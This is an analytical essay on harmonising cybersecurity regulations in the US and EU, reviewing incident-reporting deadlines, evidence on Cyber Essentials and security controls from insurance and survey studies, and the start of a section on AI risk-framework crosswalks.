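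Some of the reported repetition is hard to defend on security grounds. One participant told GAO that an organisation in their sector could have up to seven auditors asking for the same information. Banks report that they can reuse only 30 per cent of the documents they prepare for one regulator's examination, because the next regulator's examination differs slightly in scope and timing.

But the figures cover all compliance work, including work that isn't duplicated. Suppose a security team of 20 spends 40 per cent of its time on compliance, the equivalent of eight people. If a quarter of that work repeats work already done for another agency, perfect harmonisation would free the equivalent of two people.

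Some compliance work also improves security. For example, a manager who spends a week installing multi-factor authentication because a regulation requires it might record that week as compliance. A few participants told GAO that before federal rules existed, it was difficult to get executives to invest in cybersecurity at all. If they are right, companies have some of the money they say they spend on compliance because of those rules.

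Testing the claim would require records of how security staff divide their time between running a safeguard, proving once that it is there, and proving it again to someone else. Researchers could then study what happens when the rules change, for instance when one regulator starts accepting another's form. If duplication crowds out security work, the affected companies should then fix known flaws faster, detect intrusions sooner or suffer fewer breaches than similar companies whose rules stayed the same. Comparing heavily and lightly regulated sectors would mislead, because regulators tend to concentrate on the sectors where an attack would do the most damage. Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind.

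### Why harmonisation stalled

Almost everyone who responded to ONCD supported harmonisation. However, R Street Institute (2024), a think tank that analysed the responses, found that ONCD wanted a common set of baseline requirements across sectors, while many respondents wanted rules tailored to their own sector. Tailored rules could satisfy both a bank and a pipeline company but leave a firm that works in both sectors no better off.

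ONCD also lacks the power to make regulators harmonise their rules. Federal law makes it responsible for coordinating efforts to streamline cybersecurity rules, but many regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), are independent agencies, and each works from its own statutes. Participants in GAO's 2025 panels said agencies would not harmonise on their own and that some federal body needed the authority to direct them. They thought reciprocity had made the least progress. One said the government was "no closer today than we were 10 years ago" to a solution.

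Healey and Dab list eight causes of the differences between rules. Some are little more than habit. The SEC's 2023 rule gave companies four business days to report cyber incidents because they already had four days to report other events that matter to investors. Other differences seem arbitrary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, publishes security goals that cover risks from suppliers, which the government's security directive for pipelines does not mention. The directive has controls missing from CISA's goals, such as the ability to block connections from known malicious servers.

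Some differences between rules are useful, though. When a ransomware attack disrupted Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, the government needed to know immediately to judge the danger to the public. Data for pricing cyber insurance can arrive over weeks or months. A single reporting deadline would be too late for emergencies or needlessly early for insurance data. Harmonisation therefore requires someone to decide which differences to keep, and agencies have little reason to accept each other's opinions about their own rules.

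Cybersecurity Dive reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations promised to rationalise the rules. The main efforts since 2022 have had little to show:

| Effort | Purpose | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' forum, relaunched in 2022 | Voluntary talks on making rules more consistent | Inactive since late 2024 |
| Cyber Incident Reporting Council | Eight recommendations in 2023, including common definitions and deadlines | No progress report by May 2026 |
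| National Security Memorandum 22, April 2024 | A harmonisation plan by April 2025 | Work paused in 2025; memorandum still under review in June 2026 |
| ONCD's reciprocity pilot, 2024 | Test reciprocity in part of one sector | Due to finish in 2025; no published results |
| National cyber strategy, March 2026 | Streamline rules and reduce compliance burdens | No implementation plan by July 2026 |

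The change of administration explains some of the delay, since the new administration paused work under its predecessor's memorandum while reviewing that memorandum. But even before the 2024 election, ONCD's *We Need to Harmonize Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024) described the trend as "generally heading toward more fragmentation". ONCD did not answer the questions GAO sent in September 2025 and June 2026, so outsiders know little about its current plans.

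ONCD wanted the pilot to show how to build reciprocity into a regulatory approach designed from the ground up. Even if it had succeeded, it would have left open how to persuade regulators who already have rules, assessors and legal duties to rely on each other's findings. That is harder, and FedRAMP struggled with it even though its agencies shared a catalogue of controls.

Senators introduced the Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act in July 2024 and again in May 2025. It would create a committee of regulators led by ONCD. OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity Regulation Harmonization Need to Be Done Correctly Not Quickly* describes a pilot in the bill in which at least three agencies would align new or updated rules. Healey and Dab support such a committee but warn that it will fail unless it can make reluctant agencies cooperate. In March 2026 GAO still listed the Act as proposed legislation.

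Congress has also encouraged harmonisation. Mondaq's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* reports that the House Appropriations Committee directed CISA to continue its work on this with ONCD. CISA can do so even if no other regulator changes its rules.

### The incident-reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) was meant to reduce this overlap, and it set up the council that counted the forms. Several participants in GAO's 2025 panels thought it could make reporting more consistent if the government implemented it well. But it also adds another reporting requirement, because companies in critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

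These duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and later expected to finish the rule in May 2026. After a lapse in government funding forced it to cancel public meetings planned for March and April, it held them in June and moved the target to September. At the end of September, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Ampyx Cyber still described the rule as a proposal on 1 October.

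Companies remain worried about overlapping rules. On 28 September, GAO published an account of its July 2026 panel, which had two representatives each from energy, finance and health care. *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) reports that they said conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder. According to Ampyx Cyber, most of the six said either CIRCIA or the SEC's disclosure rules clashed with their own sector's requirements.

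The financial representatives gave an example with three deadlines for one incident: 72 hours for the credit union regulator, 24 to 72 hours under CIRCIA, and four business days for the SEC. Each agency also defines an incident differently. The example may exaggerate the usual burden, because credit unions are owned by their members and have no publicly traded shares, so few should have to report to the SEC. The panel had six participants, so it can show what kinds of overlap exist but not how common they are.

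CISA hopes to reduce the duplication by exempting companies that already report substantially similar information to another agency, so that one report would satisfy both authorities. This is reciprocity for reports instead of audits, and it depends on the other agency's form covering enough information and the report reaching CISA in time. The electricity industry already has a similar arrangement, in which companies can use the Energy Department's incident form to submit the reports that the industry's own security standard requires.

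Some of these reporting duties, including that standard's, rarely arise. Ampyx Cyber cites an industry filing that counted only 16 reports in the standard's first four years, none about an incident serious enough to meet its main reporting threshold. For rules like this one, most of the cost probably comes from staying ready to report rather than filling in forms. Merging the forms would save little unless the definitions and deadlines changed too.

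CISA cannot adopt the SEC's deadline because Congress wrote the 72-hour deadline into the law. Healey and Dab object that the same deadline covers reports that aren't urgent, such as those meant to show whether security controls work. Legislators who set deadlines for reporting AI incidents could avoid this problem by leaving the details to regulators, though regulators could then differ on those details too. If enough companies described their incidents to CISA in the same terms, including which safeguards had failed, the agency would have some of the outcome data that the field lacks.

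### One incident and three deadlines

European companies face a similar problem. *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* (Evans and Noro, 2026), a paper supported by Microsoft, gives the example of a breach at an EU bank, which could trigger reports under three laws: the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms; NIS2, a directive on the security of important services; and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

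Suppose the bank notices an intrusion at 9 a.m. on Monday and realises at once that the intruder has copied customers' data. By 2 p.m. it has classified the incident as major.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Monday, 6 p.m. |
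| NIS2 | National incident response team | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach of personal data | Thursday, 9 a.m. |

If all three authorities accepted the same message, the bank could meet every deadline by sending it by 6 p.m. on Monday. But each law has its own definitions, thresholds and required contents. One rule may measure an incident by the number of users affected and another by how long a service was down, so the bank has to assess the same event more than once while still trying to stop the intruder. The reporting periods can also start at different times. If the bank didn't discover until noon on Tuesday that customers' data was missing, its GDPR deadline would move to noon on Friday.

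The example is close to a worst case. For banks, DORA's reporting duties generally replace NIS2's, although a member state can require a bank to send its DORA report to the NIS2 authorities as well. So EU legislators had already removed one overlap by stating which law prevails. US regulators with separate statutes can't adopt this simple solution by themselves.

Evans and Noro's US example involves more reporting requirements. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, a ransomware attack on a publicly traded hospital company could require a report to CISA within 72 hours and another within 24 hours of paying a ransom. The company would also have to disclose the incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it mattered to investors. It would have up to 60 days to notify the health department if at least 500 patients were affected, and typically 30 to 90 days to notify state authorities.

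Companies can often comply with rules that appear to conflict. New Jersey requires a company to tell the state police about a data breach before it tells consumers, while Virginia requires it to notify the attorney general and consumers at the same time. A company with customers in both states could tell the New Jersey police first, then notify Virginia's attorney general and all consumers together. A real conflict arises when obeying one rule means breaking another, which may be the case in the electricity industry. One energy representative told GAO that the industry's rules on safeguarding sensitive information clash with rules that require companies to send that information to regulators.

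### NIS2 and the EU's single reporting point

The EU has more power to harmonise rules than ONCD does, yet it has also struggled. Its first directive on network security left so much to member states that their rules diverged. NIS2 was meant to correct this with simpler definitions and common fines. But NIS2 is also a directive, so each of the 27 member states must pass its own law to put it into effect, and may set stricter requirements.

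Only 14 countries had fully written NIS2 into national law by mid-2025, and Evans and Noro report that their laws differ. A company operating across the EU could face up to 27 versions of NIS2. DORA and the GDPR avoid some of this because they are regulations, which apply directly in every member state. When legislators want one set of rules, the choice of legal instrument can matter as much as the wording. Because countries adopted NIS2 at different times, researchers could compare similar companies in early- and late-adopting countries.

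In 2025, EU officials also proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which would send a company's report to every authority that needed it. Evans and Noro still treated the idea as a medium-term aspiration in April 2026. They suggest extending a platform that another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, provides for reports about digital products.

Evans and Noro also want common thresholds, aligned deadlines, and a basic form with optional fields for each sector, because one website would not by itself merge the deadlines or definitions behind it. They argue for simpler reporting partly on security grounds, since governments can't warn others about attacks they never hear of. They cite a British survey in which roughly two-thirds of businesses that had suffered a breach did not report it to any outside body. The survey does not show how many of them were put off by the difficulty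 of reporting, and some were probably more worried about bad publicity.

### Whether AI makes harmonisation less urgent

Jason Healey argued in 2024 for a committee with real enforcement powers, but he now sees the problem as less pressing. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) argue that harmonising cybersecurity rules has never been less important, because AI can do much of the compliance work. They call the cost of this work the "harmonization tax" and blame it on rules that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome. They expect AI to help most with the duplicative and burdensome rules, but they still want better rules that reduce risk.

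The idea is plausible, and others have argued for broader versions of it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that future AI systems will be able to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. An article in Lawfare proposes building regulation around the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, a machine-readable format for describing security controls. Language models are good at tasks like repackaging a bank's documents for a second regulator whose questions and dates differ slightly. Small companies could gain the most, since they must often follow the same rules as large ones without any compliance staff.

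As a rough illustration, suppose an incident requires five reports, and each takes four hours to write and two hours for a manager or lawyer to check, for a total of 30 hours. If AI cuts the writing time by 90 per cent, the total falls to 12 hours. Merging the five reports into one would save 24 hours without AI and 9.6 hours with it. Healey and Pearl are right that harmonisation becomes less valuable in this case, but it would still remove four-fifths of the remaining work.

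The calculation assumes that the five reports are compatible. When two rules conflict, as the energy representative described, software can flag the problem, but only a regulator, a court or a legislature can give the company permission to break one of them. Someone also has to decide whether an incident is "major" or matters to investors, and the company is responsible if that judgement is wrong.

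Cheaper reports also don't show that a safeguard works. Heartland's chief executive complained that an assessor's report had missed an entire data centre, and an AI tool working from incomplete records could make the same mistake. AI can test safeguards more directly, for example by trying to break into a system, but a company could automate all its paperwork without doing any such testing. *Why Cyber Regulatory Harmonization Won't Work*, from the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, makes a similar objection to harmonisation itself. It argues that the goal should be effective rules, and that harmonising rules does not promise to make them more effective.

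AI could make common definitions more useful to governments. Evans and Noro expect officials to use AI to search incident reports for early signs of new attacks, which requires consistent data. An AI system can translate between two agencies' forms, but it can't recover information that one agency never collected. If one agency records how the intruder got in and another records only how many customers lost data, nobody can combine their reports to learn which safeguards failed.

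## Cyber Essentials and the evidence on what reduces breaches

Government data on incidents is still too patchy to show which safeguards prevent breaches. Researchers have relied instead on insurance claims, surveys and reconstructed attacks, and several of them have studied Cyber Essentials, the British scheme for basic protections. The government launched it in June 2014. On its web page *Cyber Essentials*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends it as the minimum standard for organisations of all sizes. The scheme has five controls:

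- **Firewalls:** block internet connections to any service that does not need them.
- **Secure configuration:** set up computers and network devices to run only what the organisation uses.
- **User access control:** give accounts only to authorised people, with access only to what they need.
- **Malware protection:** stop known malware and untrusted software from running.
- **Security updates:** install the available fixes for known flaws.

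Cyber Essentials has two levels of certification. At the basic level, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs off the answers, and a licensed certification body reviews them. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year. Suppliers need one for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or certain IT services.

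Outside experts suggested many more controls when the scheme was being designed. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the designers kept to five partly because each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

Certification bodies awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, including 15,185 for Cyber Essentials Plus (Muncaster, 2026, *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*). Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals. Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, so very few take part. In November 2026 the government cut the fee for these businesses by 75 per cent, to between £80 and £125 plus tax (*New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026). But the fee is a small part of the total cost, which an earlier survey put at an average of about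 £1,900 for a business with fewer than ten staff and £31,000 for a large one, including the work on the controls.

### Testing the five controls on paper

Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, carried out the first systematic test of Cyber Essentials, with government funding. They drew 200 flaws at random from about 10,500 in a public list of software vulnerabilities, then studied four businesses: a finance firm, a scientific services firm, a web developer and a hotel business. They worked out which flaws applied to each business from network plans, settings and interviews, without attacking its systems. Two researchers then separately judged whether the five controls would deal with those flaws.

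Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one business. The controls would have fully mitigated 95 of these and partly mitigated 40, together 98.5 per cent. They would not have mitigated the other two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the business would have stayed exposed until the software or hardware vendor released a fix.

The researchers assumed that businesses followed the rules almost perfectly and installed updates promptly, and they left out phishing, malicious insiders and attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The result therefore does not mean that the scheme stops 98.5 per cent of attacks.

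In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, a review of research on security controls, Woods and Seymour (2024) point out another problem with the random sample. Attackers choose which flaws to use and only ever exploit about 5 per cent of them, which would be about seven of the 137. If those seven included the two flaws that the controls could not fix, the controls would miss more than a quarter of the flaws that attackers exploited.

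*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva et al., 2024) started from 45 real incidents instead. The researchers used a report on each incident to draw a tree of the attackers' steps and marked where a control could have blocked them. The five controls alone would have stopped 17 or 25 of the attacks, depending on how the researchers scored the trees. Nearly all the others needed the five controls plus other measures, such as training staff or monitoring system logs.

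The result depended heavily on the type of attack. Under the more generous scoring, the five controls alone would have stopped 12 of the 13 attacks that exploited software flaws, but only one of the 15 phishing attacks. This probably explains why the two studies disagree about updates. Updates were the most useful of the five controls in Such and colleagues' test, which began with a list of software flaws, but the least useful in the real incidents, where they helped in only 19 of the 45.

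The 45 reconstructions may also overstate the scheme's protection, because the researchers already knew how each attack had worked and had to assume that a control would have been properly in place. Even so, 38 to 56 per cent is probably a better guide than 98.5 per cent.

### Insurance claims and careful firms

The government's main evidence from real organisations compares insurance claims. Smaller British organisations can get a free cyber insurance policy when they certify. NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60 per cent less likely to need to claim. A year later it put the difference at 80 per cent, comparing certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate. NCSC now gives a figure of 92 per cent, which it says comes from the provider of the free insurance.

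If the three figures are comparable, certified organisations went within a few years from making 40 per cent as many claims as the others to making 8 per cent as many. The scheme's five control areas stayed the same. Certified firms may have become much better at applying them, or the firms in the comparison may have changed. Outsiders would need to know the number and type of firms in each group to tell which happened.

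Insurance claims also miss some losses. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, states in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that the policy pays at most £25,000 and does not cover money stolen electronically. A firm that lost its savings to online fraud might have no reason to claim.

A more basic problem is that careful firms may be more likely to certify. Suppose that careful firms claim at a rate of 1 per cent a year and careless ones at 6 per cent, and that the certificate itself has no effect. If 90 per cent of certified firms are careful but only 20 per cent of uncertified firms are, the claim rates will be:

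- **Certified:** (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 6%) = 1.5%
- **Uncertified:** (0.2 × 1%) + (0.8 × 6%) = 5%

Certified firms would claim 70 per cent less often even though the certificate did nothing. Researchers call this selection bias.

At these rates, the gap could not exceed 83 per cent, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. Selection could explain the whole official figure of 92 per cent only if careless firms claimed at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That is a large difference, so the certificate or the controls behind it may well have some effect, but we cannot tell from the official figure how large it is.

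### The government's evaluation

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), could have helped to separate the two explanations. Its researchers surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate, and 516 that never had. They weighted the second group to resemble the first in size and location, but did not match the groups in other ways. They had considered surveying organisations before and after certification, but chose the comparison group partly because it was quicker.

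The researchers also chose not to estimate the scheme's effect on the number of successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. The survey therefore asked mostly about opinions. About 82 per cent of scheme users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations that had never certified were about as confident in their own understanding of security. The researchers attribute this to probable overconfidence, and scheme users could be overconfident too.

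Some of the answers suggest that careful firms are indeed more likely to certify. Scheme users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. When Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, filled in the questionnaire, it found that it already had about 90 per cent of what it needed. It later moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, and that assessment found things to fix.

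However, 35 per cent of scheme users said they first certified mainly because a government contract required it. These firms did not certify simply because they were careful, so researchers could get a better test by comparing their claims before and after the requirement applied to them. It is unclear how common such firms still are. Muncaster reports a government statement that nobody who certified in the latest year did so because a customer had asked, which is hard to reconcile with the survey unless the two refer to different things.

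The evaluation provides more evidence on the time buyers spend checking suppliers' security. A certificate works as a kind of reciprocity between businesses, because a buyer can accept it instead of checking a supplier from scratch. Buyers estimated that they spent an average of 264 minutes checking a potential supplier without a certificate. Basic certification saved them 58 minutes, or 22 per cent, and Plus saved them 84 minutes, or 32 per cent. Plus probably saved more time because some buyers did not trust the self-assessment used for basic certification.

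However, just under half of the buyers who checked their suppliers reported any saving from a basic certificate. One large company complained that being certified had never let it skip the rest of a customer's questionnaire. Some customers also wanted evidence for other standards, or had policies that applied to every supplier.

DSIT also asked scheme users whether they had noticed fewer cyber incidents since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risk. Eight per cent had, 35 per cent had not, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to say. So the survey gives a rough estimate of time saved but almost no information about security outcomes.

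### What 18 studies found

Woods and Seymour looked for studies that linked security controls to what happened to real organisations facing real attackers. They found 18, 11 from industry and seven from academics. Many of the industry studies used insurance claims. Together, the studies measured 128 factors, but they defined and tested them in different ways. Woods and Seymour therefore looked for controls that ranked highly in several studies rather than averaging the size of their effects.

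Reducing an organisation's attack surface came first. The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach, such as open network ports, exposed servers and unnecessary software. One study, by the insurance broker Marsh, asked organisations which of 11 controls they had. For each control it divided the claim rate of organisations that answered "no" by the rate of those that answered "yes". The review gives the results for six of them:

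| Control | Marsh's ratio | Fewer claims among those with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (closing off or securing what attackers can reach) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Managing administrators' and other powerful accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

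An organisation cannot remove all of its attack surface without shrinking its business. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of measurements of security explained only another 3 per cent. Anyone who compares breach rates without accounting for size could therefore mistake a small company for a secure one.

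Fast patching, the prompt installation of security updates, came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with at least one unresolved critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim. Customers running software its vendor no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

The results for multi-factor authentication look contradictory. A Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of an attacker taking over an account by 99 per cent, yet it was the weakest of the 11 controls in Marsh's study of whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers.

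Small gaps in a control's coverage can greatly increase risk. Suppose a company has 200 accounts, each with a 1 per cent chance of takeover in a year, and multi-factor authentication cuts that chance to 0.01 per cent. If the risks are independent, the company's chance of losing at least one account is 87 per cent without the control and 2 per cent with it on every account. If the company misses one account in ten, it would still pass the 90 per cent rule in *AspisAI*, but its chance of losing at least one account would be 20 per cent.

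The two studies also measured different outcomes. Marsh's figures are based on insurance claims, including claims from attacks that a second proof of identity does nothing to stop, such as the exploitation of an unpatched server. Those claims would make the control look less effective.

### How an organisation carries out a control

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation carries out a control matters more than whether it has the control. Nearly every company installs updates, for example, but some take days and others months. They argue that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. They would prefer governments to help organisations run their systems well, and they cite the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which companies can use to decide what to fix first.

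The evidence supports their point about implementation better than it supports their doubts about rules, because a rule can specify how quickly or how widely an organisation must apply a control. Cyber Essentials already requires organisations to install high-risk and critical updates within 14 days. Heaton (2026), in *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright*, reports that an organisation now fails automatically if it misses this deadline or leaves multi-factor authentication switched off on any cloud service that offers it. These two rules cover the speed of patching and the gaps in multi-factor authentication that the review found to matter.

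Woods and Seymour object that fixed deadlines waste effort, since attackers never use about 95 per cent of flaws and the usual severity scores poorly predict which ones they will use. That is a fair criticism of the 14-day rule, but a small business without security staff may find a deadline easier to follow than a list of threats that keeps changing.

A crosswalk would obscure differences in how quickly frameworks require updates, as it does with the open-ended repair times that Choi criticised. If regulators harmonise an update requirement, the deadline they choose probably matters more to security than having the same deadline.

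The choice of product can also matter more than a framework's wording. The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19 per cent of firms running their own Microsoft email servers made a claim, compared with 0.07 per cent of firms using Google's cloud email. A requirement to protect email would not distinguish between these products.

Most of the 18 studies have the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials figures. In one, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help victims restore encrypted files, so the difference probably reflects better security management in general. Because Marsh did not adjust for such differences, some of the apparent benefit of hardening may come from other things that well-run organisations do.

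The industry studies were also not academically peer reviewed, and some, including Microsoft's, tested the company's own product. Woods and Seymour find it reassuring that the top two measures, hardening and patching, are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell. But these measures may rank highly because researchers can easily measure them by scanning an organisation's systems from the internet, while controls inside its network get less study. Their high ranking makes technical sense, but the exact figures deserve less trust.

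### The Israeli survey

Selection can also make security measures look harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used an official Israeli survey in which firms were legally required to report which of 20 security measures they had and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Each extra measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an attack, even after the researchers adjusted for firm size, industry and internet use.

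Firms often buy protection after an attack, and firms that attract more attackers buy more of it. One study of US hospitals found that those that invested more in security had more breaches. Another separated investments by date and found that hospitals that invested before their first breach were less likely to have one later.

The Israeli survey did not record when firms adopted each measure, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many security measures a firm has but affects attacks only through those measures. If firms with that factor have fewer attacks, the extra measures must be the reason.

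The study's instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented a government cybersecurity directive from June 2017. The attacks in the survey took place in 2019 or later, so firms that had implemented the directive had probably adopted their measures beforehand. The analysis covered 993 firms that knew of the directive, 384 of which had fully implemented it.

The calculation is easiest to follow for six basic measures: strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption. After the same adjustments, firms that had implemented the directive were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had to handle an attack. The effect of having all six is the ratio of the two:

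−5.8 ÷ 15.4 ≈ −0.38

Having all six measures lowers the chance of an attack by about 38 percentage points. For large firms with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services, the estimated chance falls from 80 to 42 per cent.

The estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5, and its p-value of 0.09 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The result meets that threshold on a one-sided test, which checks only for evidence that the measures help.

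The instrument is also open to doubt. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the directive as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and assume that vigilance prevents attacks only through the measures in the survey. But vigilant firms may also run those measures better. Among firms with all six measures, 47 per cent of those that had implemented the directive had to handle an attack, compared with 65 per cent of those that had not. The researchers attribute the gap to timing, since the vigilant firms probably adopted the measures earlier. The gap would also fit Woods and Seymour's view that implementation matters most. If that view explains the gap, the estimated effect of the six measures includes some of the benefit of good management.

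Some firms may also have implemented the directive because of an attack, and the researchers show that this would probably make their estimate too small rather than too large.

The outcome is also broader than a breach, because the survey counted failed attempts if a security team had to deal with them. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled an attack reported any harm. Even with these weaknesses, the study is stronger evidence that basic controls prevent incidents than a simple comparison of firms with and without those controls, because it attempts to account for timing.

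### ISO 27001 certification

Companies often use an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to satisfy customers in several countries, so it would be useful to know how certification affects security. The standard requires an organisation to set up a system for managing security risks. Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of its effects, and neither measured breaches.

Toftegaard (2022) studied Norwegian electricity grid operators and found mixed effects on their technical security, meaning the state of their systems. This is closer to a security outcome than a count of certificates, but it doesn't measure how often attackers got in.

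Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that companies had negative abnormal returns when they became compliant, meaning that their shares did worse than the wider market would predict. Investors may have thought compliance would cost more than it was worth. A change in share price in either direction does not show whether the companies later had more or fewer breaches.

The British evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 55 per cent. Even if a crosswalk showed that both schemes cover access, updates and malware, a buyer who accepted ISO/IEC 27001 certification as proof of the basic controls would often be wrong.

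### Direct evidence on harmonisation

These studies examine controls, certificates and security spending, and none tests whether harmonisation reduces breaches. Woods and Seymour accepted only studies of controls, procedures and technologies, so their review would have excluded research on merging rules. Verizon's figures on payment card compliance can't show the effect of harmonisation either, because they begin after the card companies had merged their programmes and include no earlier rates for comparison.

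The case for harmonisation as a security measure therefore still depends on the indirect argument that it frees staff for security work. Buyers' estimates in the British survey and companies' testimony about time lost to compliance give some support to the claim that common rules save time. The research on hardening, patching and basic controls suggests that security work can prevent incidents. But none of this evidence shows what organisations do with the time they save. By the survey's average, a buyer with 50 certified suppliers would save about 48 hours of checking, and it could use that time to install updates sooner or it could employ fewer people.

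Five bodies ran Cyber Essentials until April 2020, when one of them, IASME, took over from the other four. If insurance records go back far enough, researchers could compare organisations that had to switch to IASME with those already with it, and see whether having a single operator changed the rate of claims.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. More than 230 businesses have signed a government pledge to improve security in their supply chains, and they can now refer groups of smaller suppliers for free certification. Some of these businesses could drop their own security questionnaires for half of their certified suppliers, chosen at random, and keep them for the rest. Both groups would have the same certificate and five controls. If the suppliers with fewer questionnaires installed updates faster and made fewer insurance claims, that would be direct evidence that accepting a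 common certificate improves security.

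## Crosswalks between the NIST AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists two crosswalks with the same date. One maps the framework to the final draft of an international standard on AI risk. The other compares it with several policy documents, including the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal. So people were mapping AI frameworks to each other before some of them were finished.

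### Guidance, a certificate and a law

Most of the work since then has linked NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, which are different kinds of document. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, with customers in the United States and the EU.

NIST's framework is voluntary guidance that groups desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies decide how much risk to tolerate and how to achieve the outcomes, and they cannot be certified against the framework. A companion profile from July 2024 covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests more than 200 actions. The framework can acquire legal force, as NIST's cybersecurity guidance did in Ohio. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, reports that Colorado's original AI law recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal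 defence, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The standard lists 38 controls. The company assesses its risks, chooses the controls it needs, and explains its choices in a statement of applicability. An accredited body can then certify the company, typically for three years with annual follow-up audits. The certificate covers how the company manages AI but does not establish that the ranking software is accurate or fair.

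The AI Act is binding product law for anyone who sells AI systems in the EU. It bans a few uses and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The ranking software has a listed use, so its maker must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and make the software accurate and secure.

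The three also define risk differently. Under NIST's framework, the company measures how likely the software is to do harm where customers use it. Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on whether its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Dhiman points out that a system can be legally high-risk even if a careful measurement finds little remaining risk. A crosswalk cannot resolve this difference, so he recommends recording each assessment separately.

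### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. EU legislators gave two main reasons: the standards meant to explain the duties were late, and so were the national authorities meant to oversee them.

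The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The first to appear was EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026, when the standards on risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity were still drafts. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

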